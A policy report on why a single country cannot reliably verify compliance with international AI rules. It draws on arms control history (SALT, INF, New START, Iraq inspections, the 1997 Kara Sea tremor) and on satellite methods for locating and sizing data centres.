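# Why one country cannot reliably verify compliance with AI rules alone, and what verification by several countries would require

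## What verification has to show, and why acting alone is a handicap

Verification is any process by which one party to a rule checks whether another is following it. The practice developed around arms control treaties, and researchers have more recently begun to study how it could apply to rules on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a limit on the size of the largest models or a duty to test them for dangerous abilities. In the literature, the Verifier is the party that checks, and the Prover is the party that tries to show it is complying. In an agreement between equals, each state plays both roles.

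A state that restrains its own AI industry while a rival secretly carries on may end up weaker than that rival. States may therefore refuse limits on AI unless they can trust that others will observe them too, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Whether one state can check this alone depends on what it would have to find out, which in turn depends on how AI models are made.

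### How a model is made, and what shows from outside

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, requires chips specialised for AI. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Operators install these chips in data centres, using tens of thousands for the largest projects. The chips and the calculations they perform are called compute, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful models of that year used roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

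In a training run, the chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The finished weights are a computer file. Developers then fine-tune the model to shape its behaviour, and finally they or their customers use it, which engineers call inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these stages as overlapping in practice and sometimes carried out by different developers.

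The early steps in developing an AI model are the easiest to observe. Chips come from a handful of factories and cross borders through customs. The largest data centres draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database compiled from satellite images and permits. Later steps are harder to observe. Epoch AI notes that the same data centre may be used for experiments, for training and for running finished models, so identifying the building does not reveal its use. An outside observer might estimate a training run's total FLOP from its heat and electricity demand, though Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing to photograph. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led by the Oxford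 Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that once a developer has published a large model, others can modify it on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars.

Most proposals for AI verification begin with compute because chips are physical objects that someone can find, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. But many of the rules that states might want concern how the chips are used. Wasil and colleagues give the examples of capping the FLOP in one training run, forbidding certain training data and ruling out certain algorithms. Counting chips can't show whether a country is complying with any of these rules.

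### Two ways of acting alone

The phrase "unilateral national verification" can mean two quite different things, and arguments about it go astray when the two run together.

Unilateral verification, in the strict sense, means one state watching others without their consent. Its classic tools are the state's own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments, known as national technical means. Wasil and colleagues extend this category to five methods that need little or no access: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They also describe a way to evade each one. A state might put a data centre underground, build it inside a power plant, buy through shell companies or make its chips domestically.

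A state can also check its own developers and ask other states to accept the result, which is self-verification. Access is not a problem, because a national regulator with the right legal powers can enter a laboratory, read its logs and question its staff. But other states receive only a statement from a government that may well want those companies to succeed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. It was writing about companies that report to regulators, but a government that reports on its own companies to a rival has at least as much reason to slant its report.

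Many of the mechanisms in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would serve domestic regulation as well as a treaty, and the equipment can be identical. The difference is who has grounds to believe the result. Neither way of acting alone gives the other side both a view of the facts and grounds to believe the result. Cooperative verification tries to supply both. The Prover grants access, hands over data or accepts monitoring equipment, and the Verifier draws its own conclusions. Verification is multilateral when several states run such a system jointly or set up a body to run it.

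### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between correctness, which means that what a state declared is true, and completeness, which means that the state declared everything it had to. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent two decades mostly checking declared material at declared sites, until the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 forced it to take completeness as seriously as correctness.

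Suppose a state declares twelve large data centres and one training run above an agreed ceiling. An inspector who counts the chips and compares the logs with the declaration is testing whether it is correct. The declaration is complete only if no thirteenth data centre exists and the twelve known ones do no unreported work. A method may help check only one of these conditions. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre so that a Verifier can check whether undeclared computation runs there, but this would not detect undeclared hardware elsewhere. A correct declaration also does not establish compliance, since a state may truthfully report that it broke the rule.

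Completeness is the harder of the two because it is a claim about absence. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to be sure that a state lacks one, a Verifier must rule out every place where the capability could be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Verifiers deal with it partly by basing their work on declarations, which are finite and contain concrete claims, and partly by looking for gaps and contradictions in them.

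Inspectors can also limit how large a secret project could be by counting chips. If they know how many chips the world's factories have produced, each chip they account for reduces the size of the largest secret project that could still exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public sources tie 15.7 million of them to an owning company but place only 15% of the total in identified facilities. The search for facilities covered only large sites, so a determined effort would find more. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which is enough for several hidden projects, since the largest models of 2025 needed tens of thousands. The method also fails if a state makes chips in secret, because then nobody knows the total.

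### The argument in premises

The case against acting alone runs as follows.

1. The facts that decide compliance with most AI rules lie inside computations: what data the chips processed, how many operations went into one model, how the model did in its tests.
2. Another state cannot see these facts reliably from outside.
3. A state's word about its own developers is not independent evidence.
4. So a rule whose secret breach would seriously endanger the other parties needs access that the checked state grants.

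The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed knowledge of one state's computations is not reliably available to others, and that unilateral verification is therefore "of limited use in this domain". Their reason is that computation is universal and fungible. Any suitable chip can perform any calculation, so a data center training a forbidden model looks from outside like one serving a shopping site's customers. Compliance with traditional arms control was easier to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that traditional arms control relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance.

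Harack and colleagues assume that developers can split a large training run across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If this is wrong, a state that wanted the biggest model would have to build one gigantic site, which would itself be strong evidence of its purpose. They deliberately assume the pessimistic case, but they also cite Google's Gemini models as a working example of training across several data centres.

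A good intelligence service might learn what satellites cannot show by recruiting an engineer or breaking into a laboratory's network. Harack and colleagues grant that espionage can reveal important information but doubt that a treaty can rely on it. Security practices change, so a source that works this year may fail the next. Two rivals can seldom both count on spying on each other successfully. And a state that learns of a violation may be unable to use the knowledge, because publishing the evidence would expose how it got it, a problem known as the disclosure dilemma. These arguments rest on reasoning about what spies can sustain, not on measured success rates, but even a very good intelligence service would still face the disclosure dilemma.

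The first premise has exceptions. A rule against exporting chips, or a promise to publish a model, concerns events that others can observe. Harack and colleagues judge that states could also verify the pooling of money and computers in a joint project today. In their view, compliance with rules on data centre computations cannot be verified now, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Unilateral methods keep a supporting role throughout, since a state that fears satellites and spies is less likely to leave a large site out of its declaration.

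Two states could grant each other access without involving others, so this conclusion does not establish the need for a world inspectorate. Involving more states is useful for practical reasons, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries and a developer supervised at home can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

A country would not need to check foreign developers if it had the only developers at the frontier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity could preserve the United States' lead, allowing it to govern frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. This would work only as long as no other country reached the frontier, and export controls themselves require checks in other countries.

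### How much detection is enough

No verification system catches everything, so a Verifier needs to know how good is good enough. A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability of detection. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls below zero, that is, when pL exceeds (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

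p > G / (G + L).

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, the chance has to exceed 80%, and at nineteen times the loss, 95%. Breaking a reporting rule might bring so little gain that a 10% chance of detection deters it, whereas deterring a secret project that promised a decisive military advantage would require near-certain detection.

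The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version from a model in which one state may secretly arm over many rounds while another watches. A deal without inspectors is possible in their model when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, W is what the cheater could then get from a conflict, V is what it gets if punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight on the future. The left side is the deterrent. It multiplies S, the benefit of the deal that a cheater stands to lose, by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the new weapon appears or because monitoring (τ) detects the effort first. The model adds speed to the simpler formula. The faster a state can turn a secret effort into a finished capability, the better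 the monitoring has to be.

Both versions assume that the Verifier acts on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the agreement. If the Verifier responds to only a share q of the violations it detects, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, pq replaces p in the condition. If gain and loss are equal and the Verifier responds to half of the violations it detects, p would have to exceed 100%, so no monitoring system could deter cheating.

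A state may also hesitate because it cannot tell whether an alarm is genuine. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a state monitors another from outside in 1,000 cases, and the other state is violating the rule in 5% of them. The monitoring detects 60% of violations and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the other state complies.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
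| Violating | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Complying | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 24% chance of a violation. Few governments would break off a treaty or impose sanctions on those odds. The absence of an alarm is not very reassuring either, because 20 of the 875 cases without one are violations. That is about 2.3%, compared with the 5% the Verifier would have assumed without looking.

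More sensitive sensors alone do little to make an alarm more credible. If detection rises to 90% but the false alarm rate stays at 10%, an alarm still means only a 32% chance of a violation. If detection stays at 60% but the false alarm rate falls to 1%, that chance is 76%. On-site inspections can reduce false alarms. If inspectors visit all 125 suspicious sites, recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly condemn 1% of innocent sites, a confirmed finding is about 97% likely to be true, provided the inspectors' errors are independent of the first system's. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, and in that respect it understates how hard it is for a state to verify compliance from a distance.

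### Why states withhold access

Even honest states are often reluctant to grant access. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring under any deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). In the model, the first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

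Without this trade-off, when openness brings no military danger, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring was imperfect. On this account, the danger of granting access is what blocks arms control, since enough access could overcome distrust alone.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their reckoning, nearly two-fifths of the world's arming over the last 200 years took place in these three cases. Iraq is the starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime. The cases show that the trade-off recurs in very different settings, but they are weaker evidence of how often it decided the outcome, rather than domestic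 politics or plain hostility.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the severity of the trade-off depends on two things. Inspections must be more intrusive when the capability being limited is small, quick to produce or close to civilian equipment, and they are more dangerous when other secrets are nearby. The first is a serious problem for AI, because the same machines often have both civilian and dangerous uses. The second depends on how deep the inspection goes. A person walking through a commercial data centre would see the layout, hardware and cabling, and Harack and colleagues think this gives away little, at least where no military installation shares the site. But such a visit confirms only what hardware is there. To learn what the hardware computed, a Verifier needs evidence about code, training data and weights, which companies guard from competitors and states guard from each other. Armed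 forces may not want a rival to know even where their chips are.

The main dispute is whether that conflict can be softened. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. Harack and colleagues count the pair among those who judged AI verification politically infeasible, and reply that this earlier work left out techniques by which a computer runs an agreed test on secret data and releases only the result. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack reports a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the participants inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks the existing technology, known as confidential computing, is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on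 it for state secrets because it was not built to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

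## Arms control: what states could check alone and what needed inspectors

Over half a century of arms control, states could check some limits alone but needed inspectors for others. The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits that each could monitor by satellite, and brought in inspectors when they wanted to limit things that satellites could not count. In other cases, national intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and later inferred that Iraq had weapons it did not have and suspected a Russian nuclear test that had not happened.

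### Silos that satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Soviet leaders had long seen foreign inspection as permission to spy, so the negotiators needed rules that could be verified without it. The State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

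The negotiators chose to limit things that satellites could photograph. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. These launchers are usually silos, concrete shafts that take many months to dig in open country. Missile submarines leave a few known shipyards and return to known ports, so the two sides could cap those too. The United States could have up to 44 modern submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950. They also agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10–15%, which made it harder to replace light missiles with heavy ones.

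The agreement does not limit warheads, although the United States was then fitting several to a single missile. Satellites cannot count warheads under a nose cone. American negotiators also proposed banning mobile ICBM launchers, but withdrew the proposal to conclude the agreement. They announced that the United States would regard any deployment of such launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Difficulty of verification was one reason for these gaps. Another was that the United States led in multiple warheads and wanted to keep its lead. Still, the limits that remained were ones each side could check from space.

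Even so, each state's satellite monitoring depended on some cooperation from the other. In Article V each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. A state that built new roofs to hide its silos would have broken the agreement even if the silos were lawful. The American delegation stressed that the promise also applied to submarines in port or being completed, which a navy could otherwise cover.

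The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists "special-purpose" silos among alleged Soviet infractions. The United States noticed these shafts at Soviet missile fields in 1973, and they would have broken the freeze if they were launchers. Moscow replied that they were protected launch-control posts. American officials raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two sides had set up for such questions, and accepted the explanation after watching the construction continue. Satellites had found the shafts quickly, but establishing their purpose took talks and further observation.

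### Mobile missiles and the INF Treaty

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most of Europe and Asia. According to the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987), crews could hide it and move it quickly, so satellite counts were soon out of date. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991.

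Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the list in five ways.

| Inspection | Terms | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect | Whether the numbers at each listed base were true |
| Elimination | At each destruction site | Whether the other side had really destroyed the missiles |
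| Closeout | Within 60 days of a base's scheduled closure | Whether missile activity there had ended |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | Whether missiles had returned to current or former bases |
| Continuous monitoring | Up to 13 years at the gates of one plant in each country | Whether banned missiles were leaving the factory |

Each side was allowed 185 short-notice visits over 13 years. Continuous monitoring was also needed at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, which assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked from outside like part of the SS-20. Satellite images of trains leaving the plant could not reliably show which missile was aboard. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates and checked the vehicles that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna,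 Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Satellites still had a role in verification, with cooperation from the country being observed. Up to six times a year, either side could ask to view a base for longer-range mobile missiles by satellite. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters, move the missiles into the open and leave them there until twelve hours after the request.

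All these inspections took place at sites that were or had been on the list. American negotiators had earlier proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but they backed away when Moscow seemed likely to accept, because American sites would have been open on the same terms. The treaty therefore left the search for undeclared missiles largely to national intelligence. The total ban made that search easier, because one confirmed sighting would prove a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles, the Verifier would also have to count all the others.

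The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. American intelligence later detected Russia testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, at a forbidden range. Washington made the accusation public in 2014 but did not name the missile until 2017, partly to protect its sources, and NATO's members did not jointly endorse the charge until December 2018. By then, President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it gave formal notice in February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Moscow denied the charge throughout. National means detected the violation but did not give Washington evidence it could readily show to others, and Russia did not return to compliance.

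### Counting warheads under New START

START I, signed in 1991, assumed that each type of missile carried a set number of warheads, so a count of launchers gave an upper limit on warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, instead limited each side to 1,550 warheads actually deployed. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

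At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads sat on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This let the inspectors check the number that the treaty limited while learning little else, which eased the conflict between openness and security.

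Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it can deter large-scale cheating. Let f be the share of missiles that carry more warheads than declared. If inspectors choose n missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one of the overloaded ones is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Even a working inspection system would catch a large deception far more reliably than a small one. If a state puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten inspections a year have a 65% chance of exposing it in the first year and an 88% chance over two years. If it does so on only 2%, the first-year chance is 18%. These figures assume that the state cannot remove warheads after inspectors announce which base they want to see.

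The United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Russia stopped supplying data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response. Each country then went back to monitoring the other largely by its own means.

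The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows what national technical means could establish. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads, because Russia was probably close to that number for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. The department wrote that the lost data and inspections had supplied information that national technical means could not provide on their own, but that restoring the data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number.

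New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but the United States did not accept. Each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites also lapsed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), Michael Elliott, who represented the American military leadership in the New START negotiations, expects that without inspections, intelligence estimates will span a wider range and commanders will ask for more weapons as a result. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the presidents of the three countries agreed in November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward new limits.

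### Iraq before 1991: inspectors at the wrong buildings

The missile treaties began with broadly honest lists, but Iraq left part of its nuclear programme out of its declarations. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both at secret sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not routinely enter.

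National intelligence also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. Before the American-led air war began in January 1991, the United States had spent months studying Iraq with the best satellites in the world, and it had strong reason to find those sites. The target list at the start of the war contained two of them, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

After Iraq lost the war, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors far stronger rights. They could go to undeclared sites, take samples, seize documents and question staff. National intelligence then became much more useful, because inspectors could now check its leads. In June 1991 they followed such leads to a military site near Fallujah, where they photographed a convoy of trucks taking away equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but within weeks Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme.

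Few states would accept such terms unless they had lost a war. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a voluntary alternative, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as relevant research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but with as little as two hours' notice for other buildings at a site where they are already working. The two-hour rule makes it much harder to repeat what Iraq did at Tuwaitha. Inspectors may also swipe surfaces for tiny particles, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has been removed.

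More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it still depends on their consent. Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in February 2021. Under the protocol, a state that keeps inspectors out of a building at least raises questions about that building, whereas before 1991 Iraq could hide its work without having to refuse inspectors access.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003: weapons that nobody found

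American and British intelligence, which had missed a real Iraqi programme twelve years earlier, described one in 2002 that no longer existed. Both governments stated that year that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear work. In November the UN Security Council sent inspectors back after almost four years away. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

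The inspectors in Iraq had unusually good access. The United Nations (2003) reported early that year that UNMOVIC had made all its visits without notice, had nearly always gained entry promptly, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew where the inspectors would go next. By the time they left on 18 March, UNMOVIC had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA (2003) counted 237 inspections of its own, covering more than 1,600 buildings at about 148 locations, 27 of which it had not inspected before. Together, the two bodies made 968 inspections in under four months.

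The inspectors found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in Iraq. UNMOVIC found that one type of Iraqi missile could fly beyond the permitted 150 kilometres, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The IAEA established that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. During the inspections, it also reported that industrial capacity had deteriorated substantially at most Iraqi sites, as skilled staff left and equipment went without maintenance, which gave it a broader reason to doubt that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors inside the workshops could judge this deterioration far better than an analyst studying overhead images.

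Inspectors could also offer innocent explanations for suspicious images. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council evidence that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. Nine days later, Blix told the council that this evidence could have another explanation, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war. He added that the weapons Iraq had not accounted for might not exist, but that Iraq still had to provide proof.

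UNMOVIC wrote in May 2003 that neither the inspections nor Iraq's documents had shortened the list of unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 without witnesses or full records, and could not later show what had happened to them. The inspectors reported finding no weapons at hundreds of suspected sites, but they could not certify that the whole country was free of them.

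The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and created the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to search the occupied country. The group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors had been right to doubt the intelligence services' claims.

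The Iraq inspections are evidence that inspectors can establish facts, but those facts did not decide what happened. Washington had already concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and it took the inspectors' failure to find any as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. Inspectors might have persuaded more governments with more time, and Blix had asked for months. Even full access cannot settle a dispute if the strongest party will not reconsider its conclusion when inspectors find nothing.

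### The tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, instruments detected a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested many of its nuclear weapons. American intelligence had already noticed activity at the test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, and officials in Washington suspected that it had carried out a small test. They asked Moscow for an explanation, and within two weeks newspapers reported their suspicion.

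Seismic data soon pointed elsewhere. A tremor sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. If the waves travel at speeds v₁ and v₂ and arrive t seconds apart, the distance to the source is

d = t × v₁v₂ / (v₁ − v₂).

At typical speeds of 8 and 4.6 kilometres a second, the two waves arrive one second further apart for about every 11 kilometres they travel, so a gap of 100 seconds puts the source roughly 1,100 kilometres away. One station's reading gives a circle of possible locations, and the source lies near the point where the circles from several stations cross. Using recordings from stations in Norway, Finland and elsewhere, researchers placed the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller tremor in the same area about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

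Many of these recordings came from a network that countries were building to monitor the new treaty. Scientists outside government could study them, and several publicly challenged the American suspicion. In November the CIA released the findings of a panel of outside experts, who concluded that the tremor was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site and was not a nuclear explosion.

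The United States had excellent instruments of its own, but its officials misread the data. They linked two real observations, the activity on land and the tremor at sea, into an explanation that matched their fears. Sharing the recordings let people with no stake in that explanation test it. The seismic data ruled out a nuclear explosion at the time and place of the tremor, but not every small experiment at the site, which only a visit could have examined. The treaty provides for such visits, but it has never entered into force.

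AI has no obvious equivalent to seismology. Seismic waves from an underground nuclear test reach instruments in many countries, whether or not the tester agrees to be monitored. A data centre's heat and power use cannot show which computation it is running. States could still pool satellite images and power data so that several teams could check one government's accusation before it became a fixed position.

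### Whether AI compute can be watched like silos

Satellites cannot check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because the equipment that can grow anthrax is indoors and can also make vaccines. The convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the SALT agreements, and still has no inspectors or verification protocol. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists began to defect in 1989. Governments spent six years negotiating a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose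 commercial and defence secrets.

National means worked for SALT because silos had several features that bioweapons plants lacked. AI compute has some of them.

| Condition | Missile silos | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Silo fields cover open country | True of the largest data centres, but developers may be able to spread training across smaller ones |
| Countable | A silo holds one missile | Satellites show buildings, not the number of chips inside |
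| Outdoors | Digging and silo doors are visible | Cooling equipment and power lines are visible, but chips are not |
| Tied to one use | A silo has little civilian use | The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers |
| Slow to change | A new silo takes many months | A new data centre also takes many months, but a new computation can start within minutes |

The first three conditions hold in part, so they allow useful but limited monitoring. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to broadly track one another's investment in compute and power without cooperation. The last two conditions fail more seriously. A state watching a silo field would see an expansion coming, but it might see no change when a data centre switched to a forbidden use.

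There is a good case that this standard is too strict, because treaties can survive imperfect monitoring when both sides want to keep them and small violations bring little advantage. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits satellites, not people on the ground, with ensuring compliance with the Interim Agreement. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years without on-site inspections, despite a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union defended the radar for years, admitted the violation in 1989 and tore it down. New START went three years without data exchanges or inspections, yet the State Department estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded the treaty's limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting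 U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

These examples show that some treaties can work without inspectors. They also suggest where unilateral monitoring might be enough for AI. States could agree not to build data centres above a certain size and promise, as in SALT, not to hide construction or interfere with satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that such commitments, together with data exchanges, would make remote sensing more effective. A size limit would resemble the limits on silos, and another state might detect a large breach long before the building was finished.

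A limit on how those data centres are used would resemble New START's limit on warheads. But by 2023 the United States had years of Russian declarations and inspections to build on, and each side had so many warheads that a few more hardly mattered. No comparable record exists for AI, and a small violation might matter more. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can do with the same amount of compute. If so, the parties would have to keep lowering a size limit that was safe when they signed, and it would come to cover smaller data centres, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

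## Searching for hidden data centres from outside

Researchers outside government already find the largest data centres using commercial satellite images, public records and company statements, so checking a limit on data centre size does not always require spy satellites. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and a developer willing to take longer could complete a large training run at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

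### How researchers find a data centre

A search usually begins with a written lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, third-party databases and social media posts among its starting points. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned satellite images of the county and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

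Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units with large fans stand around the buildings or on their roofs, backup generators stand in rows alongside, and an electrical substation stands close by. The cooling units are the most informative, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building. Researchers count the units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They then calculate

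IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the power used by the servers and network, gives an estimated number of chips.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, although the researchers had tuned the model partly on those comparisons. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the researchers first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard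 buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips.

Permits help correct such errors. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may also contain blueprints and the owner's name. But many governments publish no such documents, and plans change after companies file them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications.

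Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much researchers can learn about a data centre in China. Satellite images showed land being cleared in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was finished, and coloured streaks on some of its cooling fans indicated that they were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above some of that building's cooling towers, and in May cars were parked outside a second building, whose fans had also started. By August the researchers estimated that the site used 170 MW of IT power and held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

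The researchers used satellite images to establish the dates and identify the cooling equipment. To estimate the chips, they also relied on company disclosures, the chips Huawei had available at the time, and a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. A company or government that wanted to mislead them could have given false figures without changing anything visible from above.

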